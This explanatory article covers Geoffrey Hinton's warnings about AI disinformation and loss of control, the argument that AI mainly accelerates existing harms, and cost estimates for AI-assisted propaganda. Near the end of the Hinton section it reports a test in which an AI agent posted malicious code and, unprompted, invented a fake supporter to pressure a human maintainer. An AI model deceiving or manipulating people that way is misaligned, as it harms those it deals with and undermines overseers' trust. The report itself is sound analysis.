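# Hinton's 2023 warning about AI disinformation, and the argument that AI mainly accelerates existing human harms

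## What did Geoffrey Hinton warn of in 2023?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks led to today's chatbots and image generators. In May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he had left Google. Over the following months he told newspapers, broadcasters and a conference audience that the technology he had helped to create was dangerous. One danger he named was a flood of false text, pictures and video that ordinary people could not tell from the truth.

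That warning is consistent with the acceleration argument, the view of many AI critics that AI is dangerous mainly because it causes harms people already cause, only faster, more cheaply and at larger scale. Propagandists, for example, forged photographs and planted stories long before computers. But Hinton did not hold this view. In the same interviews he said that AI systems might come to outthink people and take control from them, a danger with no human precedent.

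### Hinton and the technology

Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learns a task without hand-written rules. A learning algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and sends a correction back through the layers, strengthening the connections that helped and weakening those that contributed to the error. In the 1980s Hinton and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind, backpropagation, and in 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to identify objects in photographs, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Google bought their company the next year for $44 million. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award,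 often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and he won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024.

A large language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that continues or answers text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on large language models. Generative AI is the wider class of systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. People use it to make deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that show a person saying or doing something they never said or did.

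Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term that also covers falsehoods spread without that intent. If a party worker fakes a photograph of a riot to damage an opponent, that is disinformation, but a voter who forwards it in good faith is spreading misinformation, as is a chatbot that gets a polling date wrong. When Hinton spoke of "bad actors", he had disinformation in mind.

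His departure drew attention partly because of who he was. One expert whose reaction the Science Media Centre published traced the recent explosion of AI applications directly to his work. Another reason was that he had no quarrel with his employer. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him explaining on Twitter that he left so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which in his view had "acted very responsibly". He was not a campaigner against the technology either. He had not signed the March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and technologists asked for a six-month pause on the largest systems, and he expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks in the short term.

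Hinton's fifty years of work on neural networks make him a strong authority on what these systems can do and how quickly they improve. But his disinformation warning also depends on how voters respond to false stories. His work gives him no special knowledge of that, which is a question for people who study media and elections. He told the BBC that he was an expert on the science and not on policy.

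### The interviews of May 2023

The New York Times published the first interview on Monday 1 May. Prakash (2023) reported its main points the same day in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google and says he regrets his life’s work*. Hinton said that easy access to tools that generate text and images would lead to more fake and fraudulent content, until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He found it hard to see how anyone could "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things". He also worried about jobs. Apart from his concern about fakes, he said that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

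The BBC interview followed on Tuesday 2 May, according to Fortune (2023). The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* reports that the interviewer asked Hinton what he had meant by bad actors, and he described a "nightmare scenario" rather than forged pictures. In it, someone like Vladimir Putin gives robots the ability to set their own sub-goals, and the robots arrive at the sub-goal of getting more power. The scenario combines the two worries, because a human starts the trouble and the machines continue it.

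Thred's *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of its risks and quits Google* quotes Hinton as telling the BBC that AI can produce "lots of text automatically", which makes very effective spambots possible and will let authoritarian leaders manipulate their electorates. The BBC's own written article does not include those words, so the exact wording rests on a minor news site. Other reports support the substance. The Decoder (2023) reported him saying that month that authoritarian regimes could benefit from AI by "destroying truth" and manipulating elections, and Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*, listed AI's potential to sway elections among his particular concerns.

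Hinton's claim about quantity is that generative AI will make false content so easy to produce that it fills the internet. His claim about effect is that people will lose the ability to tell true from false, and that whoever controls the machines will be able to steer elections. The first could happen without the second, because voters could go on believing roughly what they believed before. Hinton offered no evidence in these interviews that separates the two claims, and he gave no date by which either should have come true.

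In interviews that same week, Hinton talked at least as much about machines becoming smarter than people. He told the New York Times that he had once thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Smithsonian Magazine gives his new, tentative estimate as five to 20 years. His first reason for the change, as Hamilton reports, was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, although Hinton said such systems had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain. That suggested to him that the machines might have a better learning algorithm. His second reason was that many copies of one digital model can each learn something different and share it instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned.

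Hinton said on CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" about "these things getting control over us". In a conference talk the same month, which MIT Sloan wrote up, he explained that a system that can only produce text could still do damage, because it would have learned manipulation from Machiavelli and all the novels ever written, and could persuade people to act for it. His warnings about disinformation and loss of control are easy to confuse, partly because both involve AI's ability to write fluent, persuasive text. That ability makes AI useful to propagandists, and Hinton expected a runaway system to use it for its own ends.

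LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejected the warning about control. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as completely disagreeing with the idea that machines will dominate humans "simply because they are smarter". The dispute among the field's founders was about that claim. Hardly anyone doubted that people would use image generators to make fakes, since a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had spread online a few weeks earlier.

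On 30 May 2023 Hinton signed a one-sentence statement on the website of the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy group. The signatories, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures, asked governments and the public to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention disinformation.

### Six harms, and a television interview

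Hinton gave his fullest list in June, at the Collision technology conference in Toronto. CTV News' *'Godfather of AI' shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans* sets out the harms in this order:

- Bias and discrimination, because models trained on biased data give biased answers. He thought this relatively easy to limit.
- Battle robots. He expected defence departments to build them and did not see how anyone could stop it, though a treaty on the lines of the Geneva Conventions might help.
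- Joblessness, above all among people who produce text for a living. He was unsure whether AI would create more jobs than it removed, and recommended plumbing to the young.
- Echo chambers, in which people meet only opinions like their own. Companies already fed users material that made them indignant, to get clicks, and he left it open whether AI would make this better or worse.
- Existential risk, meaning that systems much cleverer than people might take over and that humanity might die out.
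- Fake news, against which he floated penalties like those for counterfeit money.

Five of these six harms have a long human record. Employers discriminated, armies killed, machines displaced workers, and publishers profited from outrage and lies before anyone had trained a language model. Hinton himself remarked that echo chambers came first. Those five harms fit the argument that AI mainly accelerates existing ones, but existential risk has no such record, and Hinton gave it plenty of weight on stage. He said it was quite likely that AI systems would become smarter than people and have goals of their own, and that if they developed the goal of taking control, "we're in trouble".

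The pattern repeats in his interview for the American television programme 60 Minutes, first broadcast on 8 October 2023, which is the source of a much-shortened list: fake news, unintended bias in employment and policing, and autonomous robots on the battlefield. The transcript, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), shows that this list is the narration's summary of his "other immediate risks". The first risk Hinton himself names is a class of people without work and "not valued much". The reporter, Scott Pelley, then asked why humanity could not afford to get AI wrong, and Hinton replied, "because they might take over". He immediately added that he was not saying it would happen. He also said he had no regrets, given the good AI could do, though five months earlier he had told the New York Times that a part of him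 regretted his life's work.

In 2023, Hinton thought AI would accelerate existing harms and might also cause new ones. Writers who cite only his disinformation warning represent that part of his view correctly, but they cannot cite him against people who worry about extinction, because he expressed the same worry that week.

### Two kinds of bad actor

In the 2023 interviews, Hinton did not always make clear when he was moving from one of these worries to another. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, an updated version of an August 2025 article, quotes him later making "a big distinction between two different kinds of risk". The first is that bad actors misuse AI, which he said is "already here" in fake videos and cyberattacks and may soon extend to viruses. The second is the risk of "AI itself becoming a bad actor".

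These risks are usually called misuse, when people do harm using AI as a tool, and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Hinton thinks they need different remedies. To counter fake video, he proposes a way to prove where a recording came from, much as early printers put their names on their books. He believes the problem of fake video "can probably be solved", but he does not think this solution would help with the other risks on the list.

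The distinction between misuse and AI as the bad actor is useful but incomplete. Of the six harms Hinton listed at Collision, fake news and battle robots are misuse, and existential risk is AI as the bad actor. Bias, joblessness and echo chambers can arise without a bad actor. For example, a company that buys a screening tool to save time may reject good applicants without any person or AI intending it. These harms still fit the acceleration argument, because employers and media companies were already causing them.

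People who misuse AI can also pose novel risks, which are dangers that no person or group could pose without AI. For example, someone who could make a dangerous virus only with an AI system's help would pose a novel risk. Fake news is more clearly an existing harm, because people have always been able to produce it. The open question is what happens when producing it costs almost nothing.

### His position in late 2026

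By October 2024, disinformation had become one of many AI risks Hinton warned about. That month he opened the first Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI risk in Toronto. According to a Canadian Press report carried by the Canadian broadcaster CJME, he said that fakes were getting harder to spot and that he had given up on the idea of labelling what AI had made. He now preferred to verify what was real, for instance with a code in a political advertisement that leads to the same video on a website the viewer can trust. He also put the chance of human extinction at around 20 per cent. In March 2023 he had only called such an outcome "not inconceivable".

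By the autumn of 2026, control of AI had become Hinton's main concern. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, summarises a Guardian interview published on 13 October, in which Hinton said that people had only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that his figure of 10 to 20 per cent for human extinction had no scientific basis. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This is a fair argument for caution, but it does not show that 10 per cent is the right number. The same day, he joined hundreds of scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

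Hinton was still warning about misuse in early November, when TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* reported his fear that AI could be used to shut down financial systems or cause large power failures, along with a warning about people who use AI with ulterior motives. He also spoke of a widening gap between rich and poor and of "society being torn apart". However, the remarks that Field (2026) quotes in *'Sock puppets'* from the Hinton Lectures of 9–11 November are all about control: how a person can supervise a system much cleverer than themselves, and why a system that gives answers people like might not have the goals they intended. Later that month, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind. He thought there was "a significant chance of that",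 and he wanted development to slow down.

Disinformation is no longer prominent in what Hinton says, or at least in what journalists print. This may be partly because reporters in 2026 had a newer subject to ask him about, AI agents that broke into companies' systems. It is probably also because Hinton thinks the problem of fake video has a likely solution, while he sees no likely solution for superintelligence. Nothing in this coverage suggests that he has retracted the 2023 warning.

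Deception came up at the November lectures, in a form Hinton had not described to the New York Times. The guest lecturer, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, recounted a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project and encountered its human maintainer. Without being asked to, the agent then invented a supportive user to pressure the maintainer.

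## What does it mean to say that AI mainly speeds up harms people already do?

Of the six harms that Hinton listed in Toronto in 2023, five were familiar and one, human extinction, was not. People who hold the acceleration argument think the main danger lies in the familiar ones. They mostly make their case in opinion pieces and policy papers, without numbering its steps, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

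1. The harms that AI causes today, such as disinformation, fraud and biased hiring, are harms that people caused before AI existed.
2. AI lets people do these things faster, more cheaply and at larger scale, and so adds to the total harm.
3. The harms that AI causes in future will mostly be of the same familiar kinds.
4. Therefore AI is dangerous mainly because it accelerates existing harms.

Many of them add a recommendation: governments and researchers should deal with these existing harms first.

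The word "mostly" in the third premise has to refer to the amount of damage, not the number of incidents. If AI caused a million small frauds and one catastrophe, nearly all the incidents would be frauds, but fraud would not be the main danger.

### A description, a forecast and a priority

The first premise describes the present, the third is a forecast, and the recommendation sets a priority. Writers often argue as if anyone who accepts the description must also accept the forecast and the priority.

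AI may mainly speed up existing harms today, but the forecast that this will continue could still be false. A survey of the harm from business computers in the 1950s would have found mistakes in wages and bills, which clerks had always made, but that would have been no reason to rule out computer viruses. Hinton accepts much of the description of present harms but rejects the forecast. The present record is weak evidence about the future while the technology is changing fast, because later systems will be able to do things that today's cannot.

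Even if AI mainly speeds up existing harms, it could be wrong to put today's harms first. War is an old harm, and a future war fought with autonomous weapons might hurt far more people than today's deepfakes and hiring tools do, so a government might sensibly work on the weapons first. Priorities depend on how bad a harm would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone can do something about it now. A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as 10,000 certain deaths, so someone who thinks novel risks are unlikely may still put them first. Someone else may think those risks are likely but put them last because nobody yet knows how to reduce them.

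*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes a similar confusion in the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which AI researchers apply both to problems and to one another. The labels combine how advanced an AI system is with how soon, how certain and how extreme its effects are. In one of the paper's examples, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superhuman AI, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now, which a forecast of dates does not settle.

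### Who holds which version

Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, make all three claims in *No need to wait for the future*, a short response to Hinton from May 2023. They describe AI as worsening "many challenges already faced by society", such as bias and misinformation. They forecast that AI is not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, and they ask readers to focus on "problems of today". To show how AI worsens existing problems, they give the examples of a recruitment program that might favour men for a computing job because it has learned that most computer experts are men, and a website for programmers that had to ban ChatGPT's answers because they looked human but were usually wrong. They give no argument for their forecast, which looks weaker now that AI systems outperform most people at a growing range of intellectual work.

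Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and write that these, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity, are the real threat". They dismiss the danger of extinction partly because, in their view, language models cannot understand or reason. That view is much harder to defend for the models of 2026. But their evidence of present harm does not depend on this view, because a wrongful arrest is just as bad whether or not the software can reason.

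Some people make this claim only as a description of how AI is misused. OpenAI has a team that investigates and bans accounts that misuse its models. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reported that such users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. A later edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that they typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Unlike outsiders, the team can see what people asked the models to do. But it can describe only the operations it has caught, and OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its product gave criminals no new abilities.

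The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, prepared for an international summit in 2023, judged that by 2025 the technology was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", but also warned that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee looked further ahead in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, the committee thought it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. OpenAI's reports are consistent with the government's forecast, but that forecast ran only to 2025 and cannot support claims about 2027 or 2030.

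Other forecasts have no end date. The security expert Bruce Schneier expected AI to affect all of society, "not necessarily by doing new things" (Snider, *Bruce Schneier*, 2024). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. The writer Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calling malevolent superintelligence a "fantasy". He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, so it cannot form new ones such as staying switched on. Even if he is right that models have no goals of their own, a system that reliably acts as if it had a goal could do the same damage as one that really had it.

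By the autumn of 2026, several writers were arguing mainly about which AI harms should get attention first. KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) quotes Bender asking regulators to attend to "the real harms", including harms to workers, education and health care. Deselaers and Janet Heard argue in the opinion piece *Forget future existential threats* (2026) that alarm about rogue AI may distract people from the way AI is "automating gendered abuse", a harm that clearly predates AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, accuses technology executives of talking about extinction to avoid discussing existing harms.

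Branko Marcetic makes a similar argument without the forecast. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), he accepts that rogue agents and future superintelligence are worth worrying about, but says AI is already doing immense harm because people are rushing a flawed technology into use. He cites a CNN report that a US military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely identified parts for a nuclear weapons programme in the cargo, and military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials discovered the mistake.

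These writers are all on or near the political left, but the left is divided on this. A day after Seymour's article, Jacobin also published *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), in which Leigh Phillips argues that the companies exaggerate but the grave dangers are real.

Many of these critics are defending a claim about present harms, which are not always old ones. Mittelstadt and Wachter, for instance, include the water that data centres use for cooling, an estimated 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized one. That harm is happening now, but it comes from running AI, not from AI speeding up something people already did. A critic can put such harms first without believing that AI mainly accelerates old ones.

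### The 2018 classification of threats

Researchers were sorting AI threats into old and new years before ChatGPT. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that followed a workshop at Oxford, expected three changes if defences did not keep up:

- Existing threats would expand, because AI would let more people carry out a familiar attack, more often and against more targets.
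- New threats would appear, because AI can do some things that people cannot, and because AI systems have weaknesses that attackers can exploit.
- The typical character of threats would alter. Attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace, and would more often exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

Their main example of expansion was spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message tailored to one person, often posing as a friend or colleague. The fraudster has to choose a valuable target, research that person's contacts and write something plausible. If software does part of that work, more people can attempt it, perhaps without speaking the victim's language, and they can target people who were once not worth the effort. The example also shows the change in character, because fraudsters used to choose between sending a crude message to many people and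 a convincing one to a few, and AI makes that choice less necessary.

Brundage and colleagues classify as new threats a swarm of attacking drones too numerous for any team to steer, and a stop sign altered by a few pixels so that a self-driving car misreads it. They also count voice mimicry as new, because most people cannot imitate another person's voice convincingly. But con artists committed fraud by impersonating people long before anyone could clone a voice, so voice mimicry is a new method of doing an old harm.

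The acceleration argument classifies threats by the harm they cause, so its supporters can accept most of the 2018 report and still say that little in it is new. This makes the argument easier to defend but less informative, because any harm is old if it is described broadly enough. Even human extinction could be described as killing people. It is more useful to ask whether people could have carried out a threat without AI. A skilled impressionist could have imitated a voice on the telephone, but nobody could have steered the drone swarm by hand.

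The 2018 report covered only deliberate attacks, not accidents or mass unemployment, so it cannot show how much of the total harm from AI takes forms that existed before it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) builds on that report and allows for both new kinds of harm and changes in the scale of existing ones, since AI may change the risks of misuse "in kind and in degree".

### The human baseline

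The second premise, that AI adds to the total harm, requires a comparison with the human baseline, which is the harm people would have caused without AI. The harm due to AI is the harm that occurs with it minus this baseline.

Suppose a propaganda office publishes 1,000 false articles a month using a language model, and would have published 400 using hired writers. AI is responsible for the additional 600. If the office would have hired enough writers to produce all 1,000, AI has saved it money but added no articles. AI can also reduce a harm, as when a hiring tool discriminates less than the recruiters it replaced, though the tool still wrongs the applicants it unfairly rejects.

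The baseline is the amount of harm that would have happened without AI, which may differ from the amount before AI arrived. If fraud was already rising, some of the later increase would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe the world without AI, so researchers have to estimate the baseline, for example by comparing people who used AI with similar people who did not.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure. It measures the marginal risk of open models, which anyone can download and run, meaning the misuse they add beyond what older technology or closed models already allow. An analyst first identifies who would do what, and with which resources. The analyst then establishes how large the risk was without the open models and what defences already existed, and looks for evidence that the models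 have added to the risk. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defences could adapt and states the remaining uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left the analysis incomplete.

The procedure produced different results for two old harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of hacking from open models to be low, because hackers had long used automated tools to search software for weaknesses and defenders could use the same tools. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent. Abusers had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 one automated service had produced more than 100,000 of women. But users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, beginners could then operate it, and some models ran on an ordinary phone.

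A harm can therefore have a long history even if AI causes most of it today. The low estimate for hacking also applied only to the open models of early 2024, and by the summer of 2026 AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

### A simple formula for harm

Whether cheaper production leads to more harm depends on what happens between the production and the victim. A rough formula separates the stages:

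harm = attempts × share that reach someone × share of those affected × damage per case

An attempt might be a false story or a fraudulent message. For simplicity, each attempt in this example reaches at most one person. Cheap AI raises the number of attempts. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens in two settings when attempts rise tenfold.

| | Attempts | Share that reach someone | Share of those affected | Damage per case | Harm |
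|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False stories without AI | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 1 person misled | 5 people misled |
| False stories with AI | 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 1 person misled | 5 people misled |
| Fraud without AI | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Fraud with AI | 10,000 | 10% | 5% | $1,000 | $50,000 |

In the first setting, people have time to read only 100 false stories between them, however many there are. With ten times as many stories, each is a tenth as likely to be read, so the total harm stays the same and none of it is due to AI. In the second setting, each message goes to its own target and does not compete with the others. Ten times as many messages reach ten times as many people, so the harm rises from $5,000 to $50,000, and AI is responsible for the additional $45,000.

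In the first setting, Hinton's claim about quantity is true and his claim about effect is false. This does not mean that disinformation is harmless and only fraud matters, because a propagandist who sends private messages to individual voters is in the second setting, and a fraudster who relies on social media advertisements is partly in the first.

In real cases, more than one number usually changes. If fraudsters make ten times as many attempts, but spam filters improve enough to stop half the messages that used to get through, the harm rises fivefold. If fraudsters move on to poorer or warier targets, the damage per case or the share of people affected falls. But AI can raise that share, as well as the number of attempts, if the messages it writes work better. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more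 engaging and less obviously foreign. One network approached American men in medical jobs by replying to their posts about golf.

The result for false stories depends on the strong assumption that the total attention people give to falsehoods is fixed. If only their total reading time is fixed, false stories might displace true ones, and harm would rise even though nobody reads more. People may also start to distrust genuine news because they know fakes are common, even if they have never seen one. The formula counts only individual victims, so it leaves out this damage to the public as a whole.

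The argument also fits accidents poorly. The analyst who asked about the Chinese ship was not trying to harm anyone, but a single error could have started a war. Adding up separate cases also misses mistakes with a common cause. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) points out that many AI harms look familiar from earlier technologies, but that thousands of applications now depend on the same underlying models. A fault in one of these models can appear in all the applications that use it at once, and people harmed by it in one place may encounter it again elsewhere.

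For a novel risk, the human baseline is zero by definition, so all of the harm would be due to AI. But there is no record of past attempts or damage from which to estimate the other numbers. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis and acknowledged that their procedure does not cover risks nobody has thought of yet.

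## How much cheaper does AI make disinformation?

Hinton's claim about quantity depends on price. If false posts cost almost nothing to produce, propagandists can make many more attempts, and the number of attempts is the first term in the formula for harm. But human propagandists were never expensive. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, a Russian propaganda outfit, offered a reporter a job that paid between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour and required 200 social media comments a shift.

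In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used wages and workloads like these to estimate how much money a language model could save. He compared a person who writes short posts from scratch with a person who checks a model's drafts.

### What a post costs

The calculation needs five numbers:

- w, the worker's hourly wage
- L, the number of posts the worker can write in an hour
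- α, how many times faster the worker can prompt a model and check its drafts than write posts
- p, the share of drafts that are usable, if necessary after a light edit
- IC, the cost of running the model for one draft

A post written by hand costs w/L. A worker with a model gets through αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w/(αL) in wages plus IC. Only a share p of the drafts are usable, so each usable post takes 1/p drafts on average. The model saves money when

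(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and can write 15 posts an hour or review AI drafts six times as fast, at 90 an hour. Generating each draft costs about $0.01. A post written by hand then costs $0.36, while a draft costs about $0.07 to generate and review. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs $0.14, and if only a quarter are, it costs $0.28. The two methods cost the same when about 19% of drafts are usable, or roughly one in five.

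Musser's published averages differ from these figures, which use midpoints, because he drew 10,000 random combinations from his ranges and averaged the results. Slow writers raise that average cost more than fast writers lower it. At the midpoint wage, someone who writes 5 posts an hour costs $1.09 a post and someone who writes 25 costs $0.22. Those two costs average $0.66, while someone who writes 15 posts an hour, the average of the two speeds, costs $0.36 a post. Over the whole range, the average cost by hand is $0.44. The break-even point rises in the same way, from 19 to about 25 per cent, because a worker who checks drafts only twice as fast as writing them needs more than half of them to be usable.

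Musser put the saving at up to 70 per cent for a highly reliable model. He expected a propagandist to save about $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts if three in four drafts were usable, though the plausible range ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The break-even point is also uncertain, ranging from 12 to 51 per cent. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from α. Musser had no figures for propagandists, so he took α from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code.

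A saving of $3 million is small for a government. Musser cites an estimate that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. The saving would matter more to a small firm or a local party that might not otherwise have been able to afford writers for a campaign.

He also asked whether AI companies could cancel the saving by watching for propagandists and closing their accounts. If the propagandist's only alternative was to write by hand, a company would have to catch about 4 per cent of drafts to make its model not worth using. But if the propagandist could switch to an open model with 70 per cent of drafts usable instead of 75, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

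### Running costs in 2026

Musser based his running costs on 2023 price lists. OpenAI charged $0.00006 at the time for each token, or fragment of a word, that GPT-4 produced. At that price, a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. Musser assumed that the cost could be up to ten times as high for propagandists who ran a model on their own computers.

Model prices vary widely in 2026, so we can assume a round $1 per million tokens, a sixtieth of GPT-4's price in 2023. At that price, a 40-token post costs $0.00004, or about a tenth of a cent if the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Both costs are so close to zero that the simplest way to update the calculation is to treat the model as free.

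| | Running cost of $0.01 a draft | Model runs free |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| A quarter of drafts usable | $0.28 | $0.24 |
| Half of drafts usable | $0.14 | $0.12 |
| Three-quarters of drafts usable | $0.09 | $0.08 |
| Break-even share of usable drafts | 19% | 17% |

Cheaper computing changes little, because most of the cost is the wages of the person checking the drafts. Even with a free model, 1/α of the drafts, or one in six, must be usable to break even.

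The result does change for a campaign in which no one checks the posts. Musser thought in 2023 that most operators would keep a person in the process, except where they only wanted to distract people and the quality of each post did not matter. If a newer model is reliable enough to post unsupervised, ten million posts cost about $400 at the assumed price, compared with $1.4 million for a team that reviews AI drafts and can use half of them, and $3.6 million for human writers. An AI swarm, in which AI both writes the posts and runs the accounts, would work this way. Cheaper tokens therefore matter much less than models reliable enough for operators to do without reviewers.

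### Accounts, distribution and enforcement

These figures cover only the cost of writing. Musser left out the cost of fake accounts, of finding channels that reach the right people, and of evading platforms that delete suspicious networks. He noted that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than the content.

If all this adds $0.50 to each post (an invented figure), a post written by hand costs $0.86 and one written with AI costs $0.64, assuming half of the AI drafts are usable. AI still cuts the cost of writing by 61 per cent, but it cuts the cost of the whole operation by only 26 per cent.

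In Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election, writing seems to have been a small part of the work. According to the 2025 paper *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, about 400 people at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the campaign's height. Even at five posts an hour, the slowest pace in Musser's range, 400 people working 40 hours a week would write 80,000. The gap is implausibly large, and the lower count probably leaves out a lot of routine commenting, but some of the staff must have spent their time on something other than writing.

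Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, made a similar point when the company published its first report on them in May 2024. He told NPR that AI gave operators more volume and better translation but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). None of the operations in that report used only AI-generated content.

Some of Musser's omissions make AI look less useful than it is. He left out the cost of inventing people and writing biographies for fake accounts, which one of the operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024 used AI to do. He also didn't count improvements in quality. Investigators have often caught foreign propagandists by spotting identical text across many accounts or mistranslated idioms, and a language model rarely produces either.

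### The forecast of January 2023

Musser had also worked on a broader forecast, which researchers at Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI published in January 2023 after a workshop with 30 experts. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, expected language models to change three aspects of these campaigns:

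- Actors: lower costs would attract more propagandists, and firms that sell propaganda would gain an advantage if they automated it.
- Behaviour: campaigns would grow, and expensive tactics such as testing messages on several platforms would become cheaper. New tactics might appear, such as chatbots that persuade people one at a time.
- Content: messages would be more convincing when the propagandist did not know the target's language or culture, and harder to detect because no two would be worded alike.

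"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations", a paper from January 2023, expressed high confidence that propagandists would find the models useful, but much less confidence about how. It left open when easy-to-use tools would reach the public, a question ChatGPT had largely answered by the time the paper came out. It also listed what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that believes it. Making text cheaper to produce does not provide the last two.

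### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website that was part of a Russian influence operation, posed as a Washington news outlet with invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. After that date, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The change is easy to date because the model sometimes left notes in the published text, including one about the article favouring Republicans and Trump.

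In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. The operators published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the change as before it. This comparison is cautious because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change, and Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as the baseline.

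They also found that the articles covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to sort the words of each article into 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of the result, which is zero when an article is about one topic and rises as it spreads over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, which doesn't necessarily mean that the site covered more of them. But the operators had also begun to use mainstream sources. Before AI, they could copy only articles that already had the slant they wanted, but now they could have the model add it to almost any story.

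Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older articles did so slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers also found the site equally credible in both periods.

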